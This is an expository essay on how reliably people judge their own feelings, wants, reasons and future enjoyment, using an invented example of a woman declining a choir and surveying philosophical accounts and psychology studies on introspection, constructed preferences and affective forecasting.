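# How reliable are people's judgements about their own preferences, and how should an AI treat them?

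## What does it mean to be mistaken about one's own preferences?

People make judgements about their own minds: how they feel, what they want, why they want it and what they would enjoy. Philosophers study these judgements as self-knowledge. Economists study what people prefer, and psychologists study affective forecasts, people's predictions of how they will feel in a future situation. Scholars in all three fields disagree about how far to trust a person's judgements about herself. This disagreement matters in practice whenever someone acts on another's behalf, as doctors and friends do, and as AI systems now do when they advise people and run errands for them. An observer, meaning a person or an AI that forms its own estimate of what someone prefers or would enjoy, may suspect that she is wrong about herself, and it then matters a great deal what exactly she is wrong about.

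The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. A person can therefore misreport her ranking, to others or to herself. She can also report it accurately but hold it only because she believes something false.

### Maya and the choir

In an invented example, a colleague offers Maya a place among the altos in his amateur choir, which rehearses on Thursday evenings. Maya has never sung in a group, but she is sure she would hate it and turns him down at once. He is more curious than pushy, and as they talk she tells him five things: "I feel uneasy", "I do not want to join", "I do not want to because I value quiet evenings", "I would not enjoy it" and "it would not be good for me".

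Maya's five statements make different claims, though they sound like the same refusal. Each could be true or false regardless of the others, except that the third presupposes the second. The first four are introspective judgements, which are conclusions Maya reaches about her own feelings, wants, reasons or future enjoyment by reflecting on herself, while the fifth goes beyond this.

Maya's report that she feels uneasy is the hardest to dispute. It would be false only if she sincerely reported a feeling she didn't have, and many philosophers hold that sensations are always as they seem to the person having them. But she could still misname the feeling. William James argued in 1884 that to know one's own state one must also classify it, for example as pain or coldness. What Maya calls unease might be excitement, or annoyance that her colleague asked in front of other people. She is best placed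 to find out, by attending to the feeling again and considering whether one of those words fits better. Her colleague can see her face, and an instrument could measure her pulse, but such evidence depends on earlier correlations with people's reports about themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) points out for pain and brain scans.

A want is less momentary, and on a common view it consists at least partly in dispositions. Someone who wants lemonade, for example, tends to go to the refrigerator when she believes there is some inside, and the prospect of drinking it makes her happy. Maya's statement "I do not want to join" is then false if she has the dispositions of someone who does want to, for instance if she keeps finding reasons to walk past the rehearsal hall and feels a pang when somebody else takes the place. She cannot recognise such a pattern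 from a single feeling. The philosopher Lawlor imagines Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and finds the words "have another" in her head. They could express a longing for a second child or only a daydream. Katherine pictures a newborn in her arms, notices that the picture makes her happy, and infers that she wants another child. Maya can do something similar, and friends who have watched her for years may notice what she misses.

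Friends can also mislead Maya about what she wants. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kate's therapist wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him, and so she sincerely describes an attitude she does not have. The philosopher McGeer holds that whoever declares a want also commits herself to act in ways that fit it. If Maya acts next month as she said she wanted to, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether she already had the want or decided on it when she spoke.

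"Because I value quiet evenings" is a claim about causes. Maya may truly value quiet evenings and not want to join, but the claim is still false if valuing quiet evenings has nothing to do with her not wanting to join. There is reason to doubt the claim, since she refused because she was sure she would hate it, and the quiet evenings came up only afterwards. The obvious test is to vary the supposed reason. Maya can ask herself whether she would accept if the choir moved its rehearsals to Saturday morning, but her answer would be another prediction. Her colleague can test this by actually making the offer. The test can miss a real reason if two reasons would each have been enough for her to refuse, because removing one would then change nothing, even if it had influenced her.

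Maya's statement "I would not enjoy it" is an affective forecast. Its truth depends on experienced enjoyment, which is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this "experienced utility" and call the weight an outcome has in a person's choices "decision utility". In their example, a patient with profound amnesia has two toasters. The left one gives him a painful shock each time he takes out the toast, but he forgets by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the two. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

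Maya's forecast is also less definite than it sounds, because her enjoyment could change during a rehearsal. Kahneman and colleagues calculate the total for an episode by integrating the pleasure or distress of each instant over its whole length, with every moment weighted equally. By this measure, a rehearsal with a wretched first twenty minutes and a happy hour and a half could be clearly positive overall, even though "I would hate it" was true of the beginning. Nobody can check the forecast on the day she makes it. If she goes, she will be in the best position to say whether it was right. If she never goes, the question can't be settled, and an observer has only indirect evidence, such as how people like her took to singing and how reliable forecasts of this kind generally are.

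The last judgement, "it would not be good for me", is about Maya, but not only about her mind. Examining her feelings could settle it only if feelings are all that matters to how well a life goes, and philosophers dispute that. Her doctor or an old friend might know better than she does, though what they would have to know depends on which theory of well-being is correct.

### Her word and her choices

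In ordinary conversation, people take each other's word about their own minds. If Maya says she is uneasy, "no, you aren't" would be a strange reply. Philosophers use the term "first-person authority" for the presumption that a person's sincere statement about her own mind is correct. First-person privilege is the separate claim that she is in a better position than others to know. On one view, which some attribute to Wittgenstein, the authority comes from social and linguistic norms rather than from superior knowledge. The philosopher Bar-On explains it by how such statements arise. In her view, a person who says "I'm so happy!" expresses her happiness directly, without weighing evidence, much as a wince expresses pain.

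If Bar-On is right, the presumption should weaken as Maya moves down her list. "I feel uneasy" can directly express her unease. Her remark about quiet evenings is an explanation, and an explanation does not directly express what it explains. When she says "I would not enjoy it", she has full authority over whether she *expects* not to enjoy it, but much less over whether that expectation would prove correct. Her own good is not simply a state of mind that she could express. Evidence can also override the presumption, as it should in Kate's case.

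Economists also distinguish between a stated preference, which is what a person says she prefers, and a revealed preference, which an observer infers from her choices. The simplest rule of inference is that if she picks X from a set of options that also contains Y, she considers X at least as good as Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, which would remove mental states from the theory.

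Maya says she prefers a free Thursday, and she keeps her Thursdays free. But her choice depends on her beliefs as well as her preferences, so it is weaker evidence of what she prefers than it seems. Suppose she turns down the choir while wrongly believing that newcomers must sing a solo on their first night. An observer can infer that she prefers a quiet evening to a solo, but not whether she prefers it to the choir as it really is. Choices also cannot reveal preferences among things nobody gets to choose, such as which prize one wins in a lottery. An observer can ask people about those preferences, but must then decide whether to treat the answer as one more piece of behaviour or as a report from someone with special access to the facts.

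### Refusing something one would enjoy

Suppose that Maya's forecast is wrong and she would have loved the choir. Whether her preference for staying at home was a mistake depends on what "prefer" means. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds four common meanings. It can mean enjoying one thing more than another, as when he says that his dog prefers ground beef to dry food. It can mean judging one thing to be better than another, either in some respect or all things considered. It can mean favouring, as when a university's admission rules give one group a better chance. Finally, it can mean choosing, as when a waiter asks whether Jill would prefer soup or salad.

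If Maya meant that she enjoys evenings at home more than she would enjoy singing, she is mistaken about her own preference. If she meant that staying at home is better all things considered, she may be right, because enjoyment is only one of the things she can consider. Hausman argues that economists should use "preference" in this inclusive sense. His earlier article, *Mistakes about Preferences in the Social Sciences* (2011), argues explicitly against equating preferences with judgements of expected benefit to oneself. Not all economists and philosophers accept his account, and in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) Hausman responds to challenges from Erik Angner and Francesco Guala, among others. But the present question requires only the modest point that people do rank options on grounds other than their own enjoyment.

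Maya could easily have such grounds. Perhaps the choir broke away, after a quarrel, from one that her oldest friend conducts, and out of loyalty she won't sing for it. Perhaps it takes money from a company she boycotts on principle. Or perhaps it posts every concert online, and she wants to keep her voice private. In any of these cases, her colleague could prove to her that she would have a wonderful time, and she could still say no without being mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar but smaller example. Erna, a dinner guest, declines the last apple out of politeness, though she would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Someone who concluded that she dislikes apples would be wrong.

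In the original story, by contrast, Maya refuses to join because she is sure she would hate it, so if that forecast is false, her preference loses its support. She does still prefer the free evening, but she is wrong about how she would feel if she joined. On learning the truth, she might join, or she might find that the quiet evenings were reason enough to refuse. An observer who finds an error in her forecast therefore still has to find out whether her refusal depended on it.

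The best-known argument that people want more than pleasant feelings is a thought experiment. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a device that can give anyone any experience she desires. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she is really writing a great novel or making a friend, and comes out every two years to choose her next two years of experiences. Nozick expects most readers to refuse to plug in for life, for three reasons. People want to do certain things and not merely have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, whereas "someone floating in a tank is an indeterminate blob". They also want contact with a reality that human beings did not construct. In a later version, from 1989, he describes a man who is happy because he believes that critics admire his work and his family loves him, when in fact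 they are all pretending. Few people would wish such a life on their children, however good it feels.

Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes, reply that the intuition against the machine may be useful but false. People who chase pleasure directly cannot lose themselves in a game or a book, so those who believe that such activities matter in themselves probably get more pleasure from them. This is a serious defence of hedonism as a theory of what is good for people, but it does not challenge the narrower claim about what people want, which is all that Maya's case needs. Kahneman and colleagues argue for bringing experienced utility back into economics, but they apply their analysis only where a separate value judgement has already identified experienced utility as a relevant criterion.

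### Three accounts of what is good for her

For a hedonist, well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and Maya is mistaken about her own good when she misjudges that balance. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. By his method, she must compare the choir with whatever else she would do on Thursdays, including the later effects of each. So even a hedonist can distinguish her last two judgements, because the rehearsals might bore her, as she predicts, but lead to friendships that she enjoys for decades. John Stuart Mill added that some kinds of pleasure are inherently more valuable than others, and he left the ranking to competent judges who have experienced both kinds. By that test, Maya is not yet competent to rank singing in a group against an evening alone. A hedonist will also say that refusing out of loyalty is bad for her whenever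 it reduces her balance of pleasure over pain, though it may be morally admirable.

On a desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. She must actually get it, so the experience machine fails by this standard, because someone who wants to write a novel does not write one in the tank. What counts as a mistake depends on which desires count. If only present desires did, Maya could hardly go wrong except by misreading her wants or choosing poor means to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives a counterexample to that version, a boy so angry at his mother for keeping him from a nightclub that he holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger. Theorists therefore consider desires over a whole life, often giving priority to those about its general shape. Another case is an orphan monk who has lived in a monastery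 since early childhood. He may leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he has no conception of either life, and he stays. He gets what he wants, yet he might have been better off outside. To cover his case, some theorists appeal to what a person would want if she were fully informed, though this standard has its own difficulties. Maya's position is a milder version of the monk's, since she has never sung in a group, and on this view her refusal is a mistake if full information would make her want to join. The same view implies that a fully informed mathematician whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns is not mistaken.

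An objective-list theorist holds that some things are good for a person for reasons other than that she enjoys or wants them. Knowledge and friendship are typical examples. If making music with other people is also on the list, Maya can be right about her feelings, her wants, her reasons and her future enjoyment, and still be wrong about what is good for her. Studying Maya alone could not reveal the error, because people decide what belongs on the list by reflective judgement, which is fallible. Critics find this elitist. Some theorists answer with a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when they also bring her pleasure or satisfy a desire, so Maya's forecast of her own enjoyment matters again. Others put autonomy on the list, so that living by her own informed reflection is one of the things that are good for her. Even a very demanding list does not directly settle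 how others may treat her. If Maya's colleague were certain that the choir would be good for her, and were right, he would still need a separate argument to justify signing her up.

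## Do people know what they want now, and why they want it?

Three of Maya's five statements are about her present feelings, wants and reasons. The evidence that people make mistakes about these is weakest for feelings and strongest for reasons, but even the evidence about reasons proves less than psychologists first believed.

### Feelings

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people know even their current experience well. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he describes his wife remarking that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger and finds none, so he denies it, but he thinks she is right because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind. He also argues that many people believe they see a broad scene sharply all at once, until they stare at one word on a page and try to read another a few centimetres away. If they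 can be wrong about something so familiar, Schwitzgebel sees little reason to trust them about subtler experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suspects that people's judgements about their experience largely follow from their judgements about the world, which he considers more secure.

A defender of introspection can answer both examples. Anger is partly a readiness to bang cupboards and answer curtly, and Schwitzgebel's wife may have seen that readiness in his face even if he was right that he felt nothing. The belief about eyesight is a general theory that most people have never checked, and a minute of careful introspection corrects it. Schwitzgebel, a sceptic about introspection, also examined the question with the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who is more optimistic about it. A volunteer carried a beeper that went off at random moments and noted what she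 was experiencing at each beep. The two men went through her reports together and still disagreed at the end.

They had no independent measure for deciding between them, and researchers still disagree about how to weigh introspection against other evidence. In 2024, the philosopher Spener proposed assessing introspection's reliability case by case. She distinguishes between deliberately attending to an experience, being passively aware of it, and recalling it later, which have different strengths and weaknesses. So Maya's "I feel uneasy" and her later "I was uneasy the whole time we talked" should be assessed separately, though both are about the same feeling.

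Daniel Haybron's *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007) focuses on moods more than passing feelings. A mood can affect someone's whole experience without her noticing it, much as people stop hearing a refrigerator until it switches off. A woman who has been mildly anxious for years may therefore sincerely call herself happy. Even if she looks inward, she may not notice the anxiety, because it had no clear beginning and she has forgotten how it feels to be without it.

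Such errors are hard to detect, which is a difficulty for Haybron. Typically the woman goes on holiday, relaxes, and says she had not realised how tense she was. But that is another introspective judgement, made from memory, and the contrast with the holiday may make her exaggerate the earlier tension. Haybron claims only that widespread and serious errors are a real possibility, and his argument does not show how common they are. It also concerns happiness as an emotional condition, so if the woman meant that she was satisfied with her life, hidden anxiety would not make her statement false. Maya's unease began when her colleague asked his question, so it is not the kind of feeling Haybron worries about most. He would have better grounds to doubt her if she said she was perfectly content with her evenings alone, because she could have got used to being lonely.

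### Wants

A person who is asked whether she thinks it is hot outside considers the weather rather than herself. The philosopher Gareth Evans based an account of self-knowledge on this observation, and Alex Byrne has extended it from beliefs to desires. When a companion asks Byrne whether he wants to go to the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street, he weighs what counts in favour of each. *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation* (Shimamura, 2021) quotes the rule that Byrne draws from such cases: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it. An option is "desirable" in this sense if anything counts in its favour, even if it is as unimportant as singing in the shower.

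The trouble with Byrne's rule is that many things are desirable in some way even though nobody wants to do them. Lauren Ashwell points out in *Knowing Our Desires* that burning her family photographs would keep her warm on a cold night. She can also lie on the couch, judge that exercise would be valuable, and know that she does not want to exercise. People often believe something is desirable only because somebody told them so, as a dentist does about flossing. Someone who follows the rule can therefore mistake approval for desire. If Maya's doctor and both her sisters praised choirs, she might conclude that she wanted to join one when she had only accepted their opinion.

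Ashwell considers repairing the rule by supposing that people read their wants from how attractive things look to them, rather than from their judgements about whether those things are good. This would explain the couch and the wine. To someone on the couch, exercise does not look attractive, whatever she believes about it, while another glass of wine does, even when she judges it a bad idea. But Ashwell finds the repair incomplete, because a person can like something and have no motivation to get it. Maya might find the sound of an alto section lovely and feel no urge to sing in one. To notice whether she feels that urge, she has to attend to herself as well as to the choir. Ashwell also cites evidence that children recognise by about two and a half that different people want different things, and only later that people can believe different things. That order would be surprising if children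 took desirability to be a plain feature of objects.

Shimamura offers an explanation of why looking outward works much better for beliefs than for desires. Sincerely answering that it is hot outside already amounts to believing it, because answering and believing draw on the same ability. Judging that something is desirable does not amount to wanting it in the same way, so someone who infers the desire from the judgement can be wrong.

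Richard Moran argues that a person can answer the question "do you want this?" by making up her mind. His example is someone who wants to change jobs because of what she believes about her present job and her prospects elsewhere. If those beliefs change and no longer justify the desire, a rational person should stop having it. She can therefore say what she wants by deciding what is worth wanting. Moran limits this to desires that respond to judgement, which excludes those that simply happen to a person, such as hunger. His account suits an unexpected invitation. Maya may have had no attitude to the choir until her colleague mentioned it, in which case she had no existing preference to report.

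But people's desires often don't follow their judgements about what is good. *Knowing One's Own Desires* (Webber 2016) describes someone who decides that it would be good to cycle to work but still wants to drive. Moran himself grants that a person can want something precisely because it is disgusting, and can acknowledge the desire as her own. Webber concludes that the person would have to deliberate about what attracts her rather than what is good, and that to do this she must already have some way of knowing her existing desires. On Moran's account, then, the typical mistake is to report the desire one has resolved to have while the old one persists. Moran can call this a failure of rationality rather than self-knowledge, but anyone who relies on the report will still be misled about what the person wants.

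The remaining account is Krista Lawlor's, in which people infer their wants from their own reactions, as Katherine does beside her son's crib. The philosopher Quassim Cassam extends it to trivial wants in *What Do You Really Want?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. When a waiter asks a diner what she would like, she may imagine the taste of a gin and tonic or remember enjoying one the night before, and infer from her reaction that she wants one. Cassam also takes an example from Proust, in which Marcel is sure that he no longer loves Albertine until he hears that she has left and realizes from his anguish that he still does. In this account, people can be wrong about their wants because they can misread their reactions. What Katherine feels as she folds clothes that her son has outgrown could be grief that he is no longer a baby, which having another baby would not cure.

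It seems odd to say that someone *infers* that she wants a drink, but Cassam replies that the inference may be so rapid that it is barely conscious. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test for small wants. His account is more convincing for large ones, where people do notice themselves working out what they want. The different accounts are also compatible if, as some philosophers hold, people have several ways of knowing their own minds and use different ones for different states. In that case, an observer who wonders whether Maya is wrong about not wanting to join should first find out whether she reached that conclusion from other people's praise or scorn, from a resolution, or from a pang that she interpreted. He could ask her, but people's explanations of their own thinking have done poorly in experiments.

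### Reasons

The most famous evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Posing as market researchers, they asked 52 passers-by to pick the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings and explain their choice. All four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

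People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect when they were shown it afterwards. That match is the best support for Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people asked for their reasons do not observe what influenced them. Instead, they rely on a general theory of what would plausibly influence anyone, and they are right when the theory happens to fit. People could easily draw a reason like "I value quiet evenings" from such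 a theory, since nobody finds it strange.

These studies have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson state themselves. They looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look foolish. Position may also have been only one of several influences, so a shopper who named something else may have been partly right. Finally, the result shows that position swayed some of the 52 shoppers but not which ones, since anyone who picked the right-hand pair might have picked it anyway.

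A deeper objection is that people can introspect accurately on a decision without knowing what caused it. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may habitually hold off on the first garments they see in favour of later ones. Suppose this habit made the last pair seem better made to a shopper. When she says "it seemed the best made", she correctly reports the impression she acted on and misses only what produced it. According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), sceptics confuse the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is the proper object of introspection. Wilson too retreated somewhat in 2002, when he wrote that people do have privileged access to the causes of their responses to the extent that the conscious self produces them.

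The objection supports part of Maya's explanation. She may know that she thought of a quiet evening and counted it as a reason, without knowing why the thought came up or whether another thought would have led to the same answer. But this doesn't help a colleague who wants to know whether Saturday rehearsals would change her answer, because he needs to know what caused it.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving false explanations for their choices. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected face instead. Participants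 noticed at once in only 46 of 354 such trials (13 per cent), and in no more than 26 per cent when the researchers included every later sign of detection. People were no better at spotting the swap when the two faces were dissimilar, but they did better when they had unlimited time to choose.

Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of actual choices. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the woman they had picked was blonde. Others described the face they had picked, for example by praising her smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn.

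These results do not show that people invent their reasons when nobody tricks them. Johansson and colleagues mention that idea as a radical reading and do not claim to have shown it. The swap may instead have changed the preference. A participant might look at the face in her hand, find it attractive, and truthfully say what she likes about it, unaware that she liked the other one better a moment ago. She also had little reason to remember her choice, because nothing depended on which stranger's photograph she preferred. But if Maya turned down a choir and her colleague then congratulated her on joining it, she would notice.

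Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment, again with three swaps per participant. In two of them the experimenter showed the photograph and asked for reasons as before, and detection was about as rare as in the original study. In the third, he handed the photograph over face down and first interviewed the participant. He led her back to the moment of choosing by asking what she had been seeing, hearing and feeling, rather than asking her to justify her choice, and steered her away from general remarks about her taste. He watched for signs that she was reliving the moment, such as slower speech and unfocused eyes. After this interview, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps.

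Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes if they learn how to look. Their result supports a slightly weaker claim, because a participant can detect a swap just by remembering which face she chose. The interview made her recall that face before she saw the substitute, whereas in the ordinary trials the wrong face was in front of her from the start. She could remember the face much better and still be wrong about why she preferred it. Even so, the study shows that how people are asked matters a great deal, and that the original failure rate is not a fixed limit on what they can report.

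Asking people for their reasons can also change their preferences. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) had 43 female students look at five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat captioned "Gimme a Break". Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about why they chose their degree and university. All of them then rated the posters and were unexpectedly allowed to pick one in private to take home. Of the 21 students who had not analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the posters, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

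About three and a half weeks later, an experimenter reached 40 of the students by telephone. She asked whether they had kept the poster and hung it up, whether they planned to keep it after the term, how much they liked it, and what price they would accept for it. The students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied, averaging −0.26 on a standardised scale against 0.26 for the rest, although they had rated their chosen posters as highly as the others had on the day. Wilson and colleagues think that the analysis drew attention to features that are easy to put into words, and that students formed a new attitude based on those features. For example, it is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is good about a Monet. On this account, the students' usual way of judging pictures returned over the following weeks, and the poster they had chosen no longer suited it.

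The sample was small, and a switch to cats cannot account for the whole difference, because students who analysed their reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied, on average, than students who took one without analysing their reasons. The study also does not show that reflection is harmful in general. In earlier research on political attitudes, Wilson and other colleagues found that analysing reasons changed the views of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot. Maya has never sung in a group, so she is more like the people who knew little. If her colleague presses her to justify her refusal, she may give reasons that have little to do with it and then start to believe them. Petitmengin's interviewers would instead ask her what went through her mind when he invited her.

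### Preferences formed in answering

Calling Maya mistaken about a preference assumes that she had it before anyone asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that people often form a preference only when asked. In experiments he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, participants considered two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a larger prize. Many chose the safer bet but named a higher price for the riskier one when asked what each was worth to them. No single ranking of the bets is consistent with both answers. Slovic's explanation is that people think more about the size of the prize when naming a price and more about the odds when choosing. On his account, they work out a preference as they answer, and the form of the question affects the result. Psychologists call this a constructed preference.

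In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed that an irrelevant number can influence how much people say they would pay for something. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a sum in dollars equal to the last two digits of their own social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those whose digits fell in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. The digits served as an anchor, a starting figure that pulled the later answer towards it. Nearly everyone still offered more for the keyboard than for a simpler trackball, so an observer who saw only one student's prices might take them for settled values.

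The size of this effect is uncertain. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, tried the same manipulation on ordinary goods and found only very weak anchoring. But where a preference is constructed, introspection faces a deeper problem than in the stocking or photograph studies. Consider a student who offers $16 but would have offered $56 with a different anchor. She had no price before the question, so she is not misreporting one, and even perfect introspection could have told her only that she had not yet formed one.

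Few preferences are likely to be entirely arbitrary. The students still ranked the keyboard above the trackball despite the anchor, and if Wilson and colleagues are right that people went back to their usual way of judging pictures, those people had a settled taste that their analysis had temporarily displaced. Maya has spent hundreds of Thursday evenings at home and probably has a settled view of them, but she may have had no view about singing in a group. If so, she might answer "Would you like to sing with us?" differently from "Would you give up your Thursdays?", and her colleague would be wrong to assume that one of the answers must be the real one.

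## How accurately do people predict what they will enjoy?

Maya turned down the choir because of a prediction about how she would feel. Since the 1990s, psychologists have compared many such predictions with what people later felt. For years, their best-known conclusion was that people are bad at predicting their feelings, but whether that is right depends on what counts as an error.

### Level and ranking

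Suppose Maya can accept one of three invitations for Saturday. On a scale from 0 to 100, she predicts her enjoyment would be 80 at a concert, 60 at a dinner and 40 at a film. Her actual enjoyment would be 60, 50 and 42, respectively. Her absolute accuracy, meaning how close the predicted level of feeling is to the level experienced, is poor because she overestimates the concert by 20 points and the dinner by 10, and is nearly right only about the film. Her relative accuracy, meaning whether the situations she predicts will feel better do feel better, is perfect. She ranks the three events correctly, so she picks the concert, which she would enjoy most.

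If only her enjoyment of the dinner changed, to 62, her predicted ratings would be off by an average of 8 points instead of almost 11, but she would still pick the concert and miss the better evening. She would lose two points of enjoyment, or 30 if the dinner were a 90. That loss is the gap between the evening she chose and the best one available, and it can't be worked out from the size of her errors.

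Errors of level can still lead to a bad choice if they are larger for some options than for others. If Maya overestimated everything by 15 points, the errors would cancel out. But she knows her evenings at home well and has never sung in a group, so she could predict her enjoyment of an evening at home accurately and be very wrong about singing. Levels also matter when she has to weigh enjoyment against something else, such as the price of a ticket. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022) describes kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100. A year after the operation, they estimated the improvement at about 15 points. Either figure was a good reason to want the transplant, but a patient deciding how much surgical risk to accept would have needed the lower one.

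Researchers usually measure relative accuracy with a correlation between predicted and actual feelings, either across people or within one person. The correlation across people shows whether those who expect to feel worse than others do feel worse. The correlation within a person shows whether she feels better on the occasions when she expected to, and only this one is directly relevant to her choices. The correlation across people could be high just because cheerful people expect to feel better than gloomy people and do, even if nobody could predict which evenings they would enjoy.

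### Break-ups, tenure and football

The classic studies test how well people predict the level of their feelings. Their main finding is the impact bias, people's tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect their feelings. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked students at the University of Texas at Austin how happy they were in general, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never been through a break-up averaged 5.27, and predicted an average of 3.89 for two months after a break-up. But the 36 students whose relationship had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42. The forecasts were too low by about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. Psychologists usually consider an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

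The same students made much more accurate predictions about a good event. The 334 who were single predicted an average of 5.79 for six months into a new relationship. Students who were already in relationships reported 5.91 if the relationship was recent and 5.71 if it was older.

One weakness of the break-up comparison is that the forecasts and the reports came from different people. Students imagining a break-up may have pictured being left, while many of those who had been through one had done the leaving. Gilbert and colleagues raise this problem, and they next studied refusal of tenure, which almost no assistant professor wants. Thirty-three assistant professors predicted that their happiness over the following five years would average 5.90 if they got tenure and 3.42 if they did not. Among former assistant professors whose decision lay within the last five years, those who had succeeded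 averaged 5.24 and those who had failed averaged 4.71. The forecasters expected a gap of about two and a half points, but the actual gap was about half a point. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, later put the error in this study at 0.69 standard deviations. However, only seven of the people who had failed were in the recent group, too few to show that a refusal makes no difference. As far as such numbers can show, the forecasters also got the direction right, and they correctly expected the gap to be small after five years.

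*Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) compared people's predictions of their happiness with how happy the same people later were. About two months before a football game, 27 fans at the University of Virginia predicted their general happiness on the days after a win and after a loss. Virginia won. Fans who had only made a forecast expected to be 1.43 points above their usual level the next day, on a nine-point scale, but were 0.14 points below it. Levine and colleagues calculate an effect of 1.10 for this study. Other fans had first estimated how they would spend the hours of an ordinary Monday soon after the game. They predicted almost no change in their happiness and were more accurate, although with so few people the difference in accuracy between the groups could be chance.

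A larger study is consistent with this. Wilson and colleagues had 263 fans at two universities rate their happiness early in the week for five weeks, and the ratings hardly depended on whether their team had won on Saturday. Some of the fans also listed what they had been thinking about that day. Of the 283 answers given in the weeks after a game, three mentioned the game.

### Feelings about an event and feelings in general

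These studies all measured happiness in general. Researchers didn't ask the fans how they felt about the win, and a fan might well have been delighted whenever he remembered it. Levine and colleagues suspected that people's predictions and their later reports answered different questions. Someone who has just imagined her candidate winning an election may take "In general, how happy will you feel?" to mean how happy she will feel about the result. Days after the election, researchers ask about her general happiness without mentioning the election, and she answers while thinking about something else.

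Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, researchers asked 394 American students to imagine that Barack Obama had won. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his election. The two groups' forecasts were almost identical. After the election, students who reported their general happiness seemed to have overestimated how strongly the result would affect them. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted, and Obama's supporters were 0.48 less happy. But when students reported how they felt about the result, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier.

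The correlation between forecasts and actual feelings was also higher for feelings about the result (0.89) than for happiness in general (0.30). The higher figure is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because it combines both candidates' supporters. People who know which candidate they support can predict whether a result will make them happy or unhappy, and that alone produces a strong correlation.

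A group's average prediction can be accurate even when many of its members' predictions are not, as a study of 181 psychology students shows. Most of them got a lower exam grade than they expected. Those who had predicted how they would feel about such a grade gave an average of 4.34 out of 9, and later reported an average of 4.04. The averages were close, but the correlation between individual students' predicted and reported feelings was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues point out that "lower than expected" covered everything from a slight disappointment to a failed exam, and that students had not made separate predictions for each.

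The same students also predicted their general happiness. With the usual wording, those who later got a disappointing grade were 1.94 points too pessimistic. The error fell to 0.63 when students first answered two other questions, about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Levine and colleagues conclude that the extra questions clarified the general one. In a follow-up with 163 students, 63 per cent misread the usual wording as being about how they would feel when thinking of the grade, compared with 39 per cent when the extra questions came first.

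That supports their explanation only in part. In the follow-up, the extra questions raised predicted happiness by 1.46 points, but a statistical analysis attributed only 0.14 points of this to how students said they had understood the question. The true share may be larger, because choosing between two descriptions is a crude way to report one's understanding. But the extra questions may also have improved students' forecasts as well as clarifying what they were about, since a student who has to consider whether a grade will affect her overall mood may realise that it probably won't.

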